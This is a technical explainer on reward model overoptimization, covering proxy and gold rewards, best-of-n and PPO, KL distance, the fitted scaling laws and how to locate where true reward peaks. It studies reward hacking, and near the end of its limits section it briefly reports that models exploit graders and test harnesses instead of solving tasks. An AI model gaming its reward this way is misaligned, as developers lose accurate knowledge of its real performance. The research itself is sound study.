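# Locating the point where true reward peaks under proxy reward optimization

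## Proxy reward, true reward and how far a model has been optimized

Overoptimization is a decline in an AI system's real performance that can occur when developers keep optimizing the system against an imperfect score. Real performance often improves at first, because the score tracks quality fairly well among ordinary responses, but then it peaks and falls while the score keeps rising. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this as a recurring pattern in training language models on human feedback. A developer who could predict how much optimization brings real performance to its peak would know when to stop.

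Developers use imperfect scores because they rarely have anything better. As OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains, a person has to check carefully whether a response is helpful or a factual claim is accurate, and an optimizer needs far more of these checks than people can supply. People also disagree: in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers comparing pairs of summaries agreed with one another about which was better only 73% of the time. Developers therefore build a stand-in that needs less human checking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts these stand-ins by where the judgment comes from: a network that has learned human preferences, another AI model acting as judge, or a program that checks the answer, such as unit tests. Even a program is a stand-in, since code can pass its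 tests without doing what the user wanted.

The proxy reward stands in for the true reward, which is how good a response is by the standard people care about. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealization. In practice, every experiment has to substitute some measurement for it, such as expert review or an independent set of tests. The gold reward is whatever score an experiment treats as the truth.

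The general worry is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, and his own version, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), concerned statistical regularities that collapse once someone relies on them for control. Neither version specifies how much pressure a measure can take before it stops being useful, which is the quantity of interest for AI systems.

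### From preferences to a score

The most common proxy for open-ended tasks is a reward model, a trained network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. It usually starts as a language model with an extra output layer. Stiennon and colleagues showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better, then trained the reward model so that the gap between its two scores predicted the choice. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first summary is

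1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%.

Only differences between scores enter this formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of human-written summaries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets it at the average score of the model's responses before optimization. A score of 1.5 from one reward model therefore can't be compared directly with 1.5 from another.

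The responses used to train the reward model also matter. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Most of the comparisons used to train its reward model came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Optimization then produces kinds of responses that were rare in that data, so the reward model has to extrapolate when scoring them.

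### Two ways to optimize

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples from them. Researchers call this probability distribution a policy, and they call the policy before optimization the reference policy. There are two standard ways to move away from the reference policy toward higher proxy reward.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy, and returns the highest scorer, without changing the model's parameters. With n = 1 this is the reference policy, and raising n applies more optimization but takes more computation per prompt. The method is crude but effective, and OpenAI reports that in its WebGPT project, where a model browsed the web to answer questions, best-of-64 beat the version trained with reinforcement learning.

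Best-of-n sampling also makes it easy to chart the whole curve of true reward against n from a single batch of responses. Suppose an experimenter draws N responses, measures both rewards on each, and sorts them by proxy reward from worst to best. The response at rank k has the highest proxy reward in C(k−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible groups of size n, where C counts combinations. Weighting each response's true reward by its share of the groups and adding the results gives the expected true reward of best-of-n for any n up to N.

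Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), and in outline it repeats a short loop:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. A second network, the value function, predicts what score to expect, and the algorithm compares the actual score with that prediction.
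4. An update makes the choices behind better-than-expected responses more probable and the others less so, with a restraint on how far the policy moves from its recent version.

Each round starts from the policy the last one produced, so small changes accumulate. This stage needs no human labels, and Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for it. Their labelers preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. People optimize against a reward model to get improvements like this, which correspond to the rising part of the curve.

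Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for response y to prompt x becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the current policy, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start loses about 3β. Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. Whether it does more than slow things down is less clear. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the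 penalty worked much like stopping early. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

### KL distance

The standard measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized policy from the reference policy, or KL distance for short. Each response has a log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the reference policy. The KL distance is the average log ratio over responses sampled from the optimized policy. It is measured in nats and is zero when the policies are identical.

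If a system samples from the reference policy until a response falls in a chosen set, the KL distance is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the reference policy, as OpenAI notes. Accepting one response in a hundred gives a KL distance of 4.6 nats, and ten nats corresponds to about one response in 22,000. Gao and colleagues plot their curves against d, the square root of the KL distance, because KL behaves like a squared distance.

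Best-of-n has a well-known formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If u is the fraction of the reference policy's possible responses that have a lower proxy reward than a given response, then u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. Choosing the best of n responses multiplies the probability of a response at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the winner of n draws. The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average of this logarithm, which is log n − (n − 1)/n.

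| n | KL distance (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Distance grows only with the logarithm of n, which limits how far best-of-n can optimize a model. On tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically run reinforcement learning to a distance of around 10 nats before true performance began to fall. Best-of-n would need some 60,000 responses per prompt to reach the same distance.

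Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, however many it draws. That puts it at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000, and its value grows without limit as n increases.

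The formula can overstate the distance when the same response is drawn more than once, because repeats add nothing to the search. If no single response has a probability above δ, the overstatement is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This can be negligible for long free-form text. With n = 1,000 and no response likelier than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. But if the whole response is a yes or no, or if the model nearly always writes the same thing, a peak reported at 5.9 nats may be much closer to the reference policy.

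A nat of KL distance also represents a different amount of optimization in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed considerably more KL distance both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. A policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward, for instance by swapping one synonym for another, which adds distance without adding optimization. A small, well-aimed change can add optimization with little distance. They concluded that KL distance gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare methods.

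### The winner's curse

Even when the proxy has no systematic bias, the highest scorer among many candidates probably owes part of its lead to luck, so its score tends to overstate its quality. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that it affects any decision-maker who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest. In the paper's example, three options are all worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85.

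Real candidates also differ in quality. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overstatement for the best of n candidates as

√(V(1 − λ)) · mₙ,

where V is the variance of the scoring error, λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real quality, and mₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16). Suppose quality and error each have a variance of one, so that λ is one half. The best of 16 then scores about 2.5 above average, of which 1.25 is real and 1.25 is luck.

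The effect can be large in current practice. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored better on a small test. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

But the winner's curse does not by itself produce a peak. In the example with equal variances, the true value of the best of 4 is 0.73 above average and that of the best of 16 is 1.25 above. More selection still helps, even though the score overstates the gain by a factor of two. Gao and colleagues make the general point that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, expected gold reward always rises with proxy reward. A fall in gold reward therefore requires some other kind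 of error.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate selection for noise, which they call regressional Goodhart, from extremal Goodhart, in which the relationship between measure and goal changes at extreme values. Answer length is a plausible example of extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Good average accuracy does not prevent this kind of failure. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a linear model that fits past data as closely as one likes, yet the option it ranks highest is worth nothing.

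### Where to set a limit

If true reward starts to fall as optimization continues, maximizing the proxy is the wrong objective. An alternative is to satisfice, which means stopping once a result is good enough. This requires limiting some quantity, and there are three natural candidates.

A limit on search effort caps n in best-of-n sampling, or the number of training steps. It is the easiest limit to enforce, but step counts are hard to compare across runs because the effect of a step depends on the algorithm's settings. A limit on KL distance caps how far the policy has moved from its starting point, regardless of search effort. However, KL distances are not directly comparable between optimizers, and the formula used to calculate them for best-of-n is inexact.

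The remaining option is to limit the proxy score itself by sampling responses until one reaches a threshold, then returning that response. If one response in a hundred reaches the threshold, the search takes 100 draws on average and moves the policy 4.6 nats, about one nat more than best-of-100. The search ends almost at once on an easy prompt, but on a hard one it may continue until it finds a response whose score is mostly error. However, the proxy score seems to carry over between optimizers somewhat better than KL distance does. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike than they did against KL distance, although reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold reward.

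A measured curve of true reward would determine all three limits in the setting where it was measured. The point where true reward peaks has a value of n or a step count, a KL distance and an average proxy score, and each limit should be set to the corresponding value. These values may not hold for another model, reward model or task.

The peak's location is also different from its height. The location is the amount of optimization at which true reward is highest, and the height is the true reward gained by that point. Two reward models might both peak at n = 100, with one raising the share of good answers from 50% to 55% and the other from 50% to 80%. The same limit on n would suit both, but only the second gain might justify a hundredfold increase in sampling. Two other reward models might both peak at 80%, one at n = 20 and the other at n = 2,000, so a correct forecast of the height would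 not be enough to determine when to stop.

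## The first measured curves, with a large reward model as the truth

Researchers had often seen true reward rise and then fall, but until 2022 nobody had measured the curve carefully enough to fit an equation to it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did so by replacing the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold reward model. Their models are from the GPT-3 generation and small by current standards, but researchers still use the design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats it with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters.

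### Replacing the human judges

Tracing a curve with human judgments is expensive because it takes so many comparisons. Estimating how often people prefer the optimized policy's responses to the original ones, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 2,500 comparisons if the rate is near 50%. A curve with 20 points would take 50,000, and repeating it for ten different proxies would take half a million. Even this might not be enough to locate the peak, because the differences between neighboring points are small there.

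Gao and colleagues therefore treated the score of an existing reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. It had 6 billion parameters, and Ouyang and colleagues had trained it on human preferences for InstructGPT. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons, and used the rest to check the proxies' accuracy. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded the gold score along the way. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. The researchers scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one, so a gold reward of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the starting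 point.

The gold model is probably a reasonable substitute for a person on ordinary responses. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose data was not used in training, and the models predicted 69.6% of the choices correctly. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But the gold model is more consistent than people because it scores the same pair the same way every time, so the proxies in this experiment learned from cleaner data than real ones do.

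One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer best-of-n sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned as n increased.

| n | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
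| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer, the sponge, is selected at n = 10. By n = 30 it has been replaced by a worse answer with a higher proxy score, and it is never selected again. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Scores on a single question vary erratically like this, and a smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many questions.

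### Two equations for the gold reward

For best-of-n sampling, the average gold reward R followed

R = d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(a − b·log d),

where d is the square root of the KL distance, and a and b are numbers that the researchers estimated from the measurements. In the best-of-n equation, a is the rate at which gold reward rises at the very start, and b is how quickly further optimization eats into that gain. In the reinforcement learning equation, a is the gold reward at d = 1, because log 1 is zero, and b again governs the decline.

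Invented coefficients can illustrate the shapes of the two curves. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n is 0.75 at d = 1, 1.00 at d = 2 and 0.75 at d = 3, where n is about 6, 150 and 22,000 respectively. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward under reinforcement learning is 1.0 at d = 1, 1.8 at d = 5 and 0.8 at d = 10. In both equations, the location of the peak depends only on the ratio of a to b.

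The reinforcement learning equation can't be right near d = 0. Its slope there is infinite, which would mean that the first tiny change to the policy improves it at an unlimited rate. Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting curve was substantially worse at predicting measurements at larger d. Replacing log d with a power of d required a third coefficient, and the best fits had exponents close to zero, where a power law behaves much like a logarithm. They kept the original equation because it fit best over the rest of the range, but measurements from the very beginning of a run are a poor basis for fitting it.

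Gao and colleagues found both equations by trial and error but suspected that a deeper theory lay behind them. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, and a is smaller than the slope of that line. They suggested that the winner's curse might cause this shortfall, and that b might mostly reflect the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data. A reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that the two effects separate so cleanly, and the researchers conceded that the division is "a bit blurry" outside some simple cases of noise.

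*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning equation, with some success, to methods that train a policy directly on preference data without a separate reward model. The study's gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to reference answers. The equation's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL distance. It's a little surprising that an equation fitted to PPO on GPT-3 models works for these methods, and it suggests that the curve's shape is not specific to one algorithm. The coefficients still have to be fitted to new measurements each time.

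### Predicting beyond the data

A developer who wants to stop at the peak needs an equation that predicts the unmeasured part of the curve, which is harder than fitting a curve already seen in full. Gao and colleagues tested this for best-of-n. They chose their equation using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curves fitted to the earlier data accurately predicted the new gold scores.

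This is good evidence, since the researchers could not have adjusted the equation to suit the result. But increasing n by a factor of 60 increases d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, so the test shows that a fitted curve can be extended by about a third of its length.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. The researchers fitted that equation to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part, but they had already seen complete runs when they chose the equation.

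The proxy score was harder to fit. A straight line in d looked plausible for best-of-n but fit badly, because the real curve bends slightly. For both methods, extending the fitted curves to larger distances gave proxy scores that were too low. This complicates planning a run around the proxy score, the one quantity a developer can always observe.

### Larger proxies and more data

With the policy and the amount of data held fixed, larger proxies did better. The coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fit every proxy, and only b changed, falling as the proxy grew. The RLHF Book describes the plotted curves similarly. Gold reward peaks later and falls more gently with large proxies, and under reinforcement learning it falls much more steeply with small ones.

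Because the trend is smooth, a developer could fit the curves for a few small proxies and use them to predict the coefficients for a larger one. Gao and colleagues used their fitted coefficients to calculate the highest gold reward for each proxy size. The trend did not hold for two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which performed barely better than chance, and they excluded both.

The results for data were messier. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little gold reward. Above that, more data helped every proxy, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The threshold was about the same for all sizes, although larger models might be expected to need fewer examples. The researchers warned that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be an accident of the setup.

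They also checked whether the small datasets had simply given the proxies too little training, and found that the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more passes through the old ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons, and lower is better. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same amount of training as those four passes, brought it to 0.655.

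More data generally raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but a and b did not follow a clean trend with the amount of data as they had with proxy size. One therefore could not reliably calculate the curve for 50,000 comparisons from the curve for 10,000. Aouad and colleagues started from this problem four years later.

The researchers had hoped that held-out loss might predict how well a proxy holds up under optimization, whether its accuracy came from size or from data. If it did, a developer could judge a proxy before optimizing anything. They compared loss with gold reward at n = 1,000 and found weak evidence for the idea. Even a strong relationship would have predicted gold reward only at that value of n, not where it peaks.

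### A larger policy

Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, which had 12 million parameters. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, although one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's flaws sooner and so peak earlier. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. A second comparison, with a proxy of 3 billion parameters, gave similar results.

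Of these results, this is the most encouraging for anyone who hopes to measure a peak on a small model and apply it to a large one. It suggests transferring the peak as a KL distance rather than as a number of training steps. The larger policy moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps, so a step limit taken from the smaller policy would have stopped it before its peak.

The researchers offered one possible explanation. Optimization against a reward model can be seen as reweighting the responses a policy already gives, so a larger policy may start with better responses without searching harder for flaws in the reward model. They were cautious about the finding, and two policies that differ in size by a factor of five are weak evidence for a general rule.

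### Whether a KL penalty helps

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works much like early stopping. They used a policy and a proxy that each had 1.2 billion parameters, and varied only the strength of the penalty. The curves of gold reward against KL distance overlapped, and a stronger penalty just made training settle at a shorter distance.

At a given KL distance, penalized policies had a higher proxy score than unpenalized ones but no more gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. A LessWrong reader pointed out that a penalized run must therefore end with a different policy from a run stopped early, and that the gold model happens to rate the two equally. Gao and colleagues had no good explanation, but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to cover the same distance and that the extra steps do something odd. They said they were less confident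 in this result than in the rest of the paper because they had seen it disappear under other training settings, although it had also reappeared in other environments.

Even the runs without a penalty had some restraint, because PPO's own limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from the starting point. Gao and colleagues noted that this built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and said they did not know why.

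Other researchers have reached different conclusions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance but requires more training steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with and without a penalty, and stopped the runs early based on how often a judge preferred the policy's responses to reference answers. With 3 billion parameters, the judge preferred the penalized model's responses 52.8% of the time and the unpenalized model's 44.2% of the time. With half a billion parameters, the rates were 16.9% and 12.8%. The two versions should have scored about the same if a penalty did nothing more than early stopping.

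Ackermann and colleagues also tried updating the reference policy during training, so that the penalty applied to drift from a recent version of the policy rather than from the original. On a summarization task with a gold reward model, this gave higher gold scores than a fixed reference did at any penalty strength, including weaker penalties that also let the policy move further. This suggests that the overlap in the 2022 measurements was particular to that setup, and that a peak measured without a penalty may not be a reliable guide to a run with one. It doesn't show that those measurements were wrong, because Ackermann and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from PPO.

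### KL distance and proxy score as measures of optimization

Reinforcement learning covers far more KL distance than best-of-n because its updates build on one another, whereas best-of-n always samples from the original policy. Without a KL penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so each step added about the same amount to d. The RLHF Book says the KL distances in the reinforcement learning plots are about ten times those in the best-of-n plots, though the curves have the same general shape.

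In principle, reinforcement learning could reach the same proxy reward at a smaller KL distance. For any limit on KL distance, there is an ideal policy, the one with the highest average proxy reward within that limit. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n comes close to this ideal asymptotically. In worked examples, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n won nearly as many comparisons against the reference policy as any policy at the same distance could. The extra distance therefore seems to come from how algorithms such as PPO search for a good policy. Developers accept it to save computation. OpenAI notes that best-of-n gains more per nat at small distances, but reinforcement learning needs less computation to reach large ones.

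Multiplying the KL distance at which best-of-n peaks by ten would give only a rough guess at where reinforcement learning peaks, since the ratio comes from comparing two sets of plots by eye. Gao and colleagues said they used KL distance mostly because earlier work did.

Plotting gold reward against proxy score instead made the two optimizers look more alike, but their curves still differed. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak. A proxy threshold taken from best-of-n could therefore stop a reinforcement learning run while its gold reward was still rising.

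The proxy score was a rough guide across optimizers, but it was a poor one across KL penalties. In these experiments, a penalty raised the proxy score without raising the gold reward, so the same proxy score could correspond to different gold rewards depending on the strength of the penalty. Gold reward at a given KL distance did not change with the penalty, and KL distance located the peak consistently across two policy sizes. However, the distances measured for one optimizer did not help locate the peak for the other.

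True reward presumably declines because the policy has moved to responses that the proxy cannot score accurately, and neither quantity measures this directly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a method that uses the kind of responses in the proxy's training data to estimate which responses it can score accurately, and tries to keep the policy among them. Policies trained this way avoided overoptimization at KL distances larger than those where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to decline. This suggests that the direction in which a policy moves matters as well as the distance, so the KL distance of a peak depends partly on the direction in which a particular algorithm tends to move the policy.

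### Limits of the experiment

Gao and colleagues considered the use of a gold model as the truth to be the experiment's most important limitation. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but it cannot detect differences between the gold model's labels and what people want. For example, human labelers may choose responses that only look good, and a reward model trained on their choices will also reward responses for looking good. In their LessWrong post, Gao and colleagues wrote that most of the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do plausibly lies in this mismatch.

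The gold model and the proxies also all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared some flaws. When a policy exploits a shared flaw, the gold score rises along with the proxy score, so the exploit looks like an improvement. The 2023 conference version of the paper therefore describes the method as giving only a lower bound on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues expected the underestimate to grow as the proxy approached the size of the gold model, and their largest proxy was half that size. The curves for the largest proxies therefore look the safest but are also the most likely to understate overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues used a larger size gap, with proxies of at most 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion.

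All the published curves come from one environment, the general instructions that customers and labelers wrote for InstructGPT, and mostly from default PPO settings. The researchers mention seeing similar-looking results in WebGPT. The same shape has since appeared with quite different rewards. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward was a score for how well responses to medical questions met a list of criteria, called a rubric. On a separate and harder medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. These runs support the general pattern of a rise and a fall, but they don't test whether the fitted coefficients apply outside InstructGPT.

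None of the policies could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They came to produce high-scoring nonsense through selection and small updates, which is probably why the curves are so smooth. Gao and colleagues advised caution in extrapolating from their equations, which might break down if more capable systems one day work out how to exploit a proxy, perhaps quite suddenly. The RLHF Book describes models in current large-scale training exploiting graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

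## Calculating the peak from a fitted curve, and the cost of missing it

As long as the equations that Gao and colleagues fitted hold, a developer who has estimated a and b can calculate where the gold reward peaks. The curve is flat at its peak, so the calculation consists of finding where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward is ad − bd² and its slope is a − 2bd, which gives a peak at

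d* = a/(2b).

Putting this value back into the equation gives a peak height of a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or an n of about 147, and the gold reward there is 1.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1),

and its height is b·d*. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.36.

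A caption error in the original paper could mislead anyone repeating the calculation. Gao and colleagues chart the maximum best-of-n score that their equation predicts for each proxy, but the caption gives the formula for that maximum as a/(2b), which is the peak's location. In the example above, the location is 2 and the maximum score is 1.

### Small errors in the coefficients

The early part of a best-of-n curve constrains b much less than it constrains a. For example, a curve with a = 1 and b = 0.25 peaks at n of about 147, while one with a = 1.05 and b = 0.30 peaks at about 57. Up to d = 1, where n is about 6, the two curves never differ by more than 0.0125. Gold scores have a standard deviation of one, so reducing the standard error of an average to 0.0125 takes about 6,400 independent responses, and telling the curves apart would take several times more.

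The two curves are hard to tell apart because b multiplies d², which is small near the start, and a slightly higher a can make up for a higher b. Converting d to n then magnifies the difference, so reducing d at the peak by an eighth cuts the corresponding n by about 60%.

Under reinforcement learning, the peak's location is an exponential function of a/b. Lowering b by 10%, from 0.5 to 0.45, moves the peak from 7.4 to 11.5 nats. Later peaks are even more sensitive. When b is 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, and lowering b by 10% moves it to 35. Since larger proxies had a lower b and the same a, the peak should be hardest to calculate for the best proxies.

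The choice of equation also affects where the calculated peak falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a quadratic curve in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted its data about as well as the logarithmic equation. Two such curves can nearly coincide over a range of d and still peak far apart. For example, the reinforcement learning curve with a = 1 and b = 0.5 peaks at 7.4 nats. The quadratic that starts from zero and meets this curve at d = 1 and d = 2 differs from it by less than 0.05 between those points, but peaks at 3.8 nats.

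### What a miss costs

A developer can miss the peak by a fair margin and lose little true reward. If optimization stops at c times d*, best-of-n achieves a fraction c(2 − c) of the gain available at the peak, and reinforcement learning achieves c(1 − ln c). Neither fraction depends on a or b.

| Stopping point as a multiple of d* | As a multiple of the peak's KL distance | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
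|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

Close to the peak, the loss in true reward grows with the square of the error in d. A 10% error loses 1% of the gain under best-of-n and about half that under reinforcement learning. A developer who stops at n = 57 when the true peak is at n = 147 loses only 1.6% of the gain and uses less than half the samples. Such small differences also make the peak hard to find by measurement, because an experiment would have to detect that 1.6% to tell the two values of n apart.

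Going past the peak with best-of-n also loses little at first. With the peak at n = 147, sampling 1,000 responses per prompt loses less than 5% of the gain, and sampling about 22,000 loses a quarter of it. Computing costs would probably stop most developers sooner.

Reinforcement learning makes it much easier to go too far, because without a KL penalty, doubling d takes only about twice as many training steps. Stopping at twice d* loses 39% of the gain, while stopping at half of d* loses 15%. A developer who knows d* only to within a factor of two should therefore lean toward stopping early.

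Whether to err toward stopping early or late depends on how the developer handles the uncertainty. Both equations are linear in a and b, so the expected gold reward at any distance is the reward calculated from the average coefficients. The stopping point with the highest expected gold reward is therefore the peak of the curve with average coefficients, which can be far from the average of the possible peaks. Suppose a = 1 under reinforcement learning, and b is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The possible peaks are at d = 10.3 and d = 1.5, and stopping at their average, d = 5.9, gives an expected gold reward of 0.65. The curve with the average b of 0.5 peaks at d = 2.7, where the expected gold reward is 1.36.

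### Error bars on real peaks

Researchers have published few error bars for the location of a peak. Aouad and colleagues, for example, picked the best n from a grid of tested values and gave no interval for it. They fitted an equation only to the peak's height.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how uncertain a peak can be. It uses math problems, where the true reward is whether an answer is correct. A Qwen model generated 256 answers to each problem in two standard test sets, and four reward models scored the answers with and without the question attached, which made 16 combinations. In 13 of them, accuracy was highest at some n below 256, so a plot would seem to show a peak. But in 12 of those 13, the 95% interval for the subsequent drop included zero. The exception was the Tulu-3 reward model scoring answers without the question,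 where accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points, with an interval of 3 to 9 points.

Estimates of the peak's location agreed only where the drop was clear. In the exceptional case, every method put the peak at n = 3 or 4. When the same reward model was given the questions, a direct calculation from the ranked answers put the peak at n = 68, but estimates from smoothed data ranged from 6 to 45. Smoothing probably distorts the estimate here because best-of-68 mostly picks from the top 1 or 2% of scores, and a histogram with 16 bins groups the top 6% together. The drop after n = 68 was only half a percentage point and may not be real, so choosing the wrong n would have made little difference.

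Reinforcement learning has the additional problem that each run gives only one noisy curve. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using language models of various sizes as judges and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. They rated each policy in Elo points, the chess scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. They gave 95% intervals for differences in peak height between two kinds of judge, but not for the training step at which a run peaked. They calculated the height intervals by resampling stored comparisons, so the intervals leave out any variation between training runs.

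On average, policies trained with judges that answered immediately lost 60 Elo points between their best snapshot and their last, and those trained with judges that reasoned first lost 130. Part of this loss is probably the winner's curse, since the highest of about 47 noisy ratings tends to be an overestimate. In one separate comparison, the ratings of two policies moved by 76 and 128 points in ten training steps. Such swings make it hard to tell at which step a run peaked. They also inflate the measured peak, which is presumably why Raychev and colleagues also reported the average of each run's five best snapshots.

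The horizontal axis can also be unreliable. Raychev and colleagues fitted curves against KL distance but did not rely on the fits as evidence, because they could not fully reconstruct how earlier software had processed the distances. Some saved values were negative, which is impossible for a true KL distance. They concluded that their plots did not establish a safe limit.

### Single prompts and hidden groups

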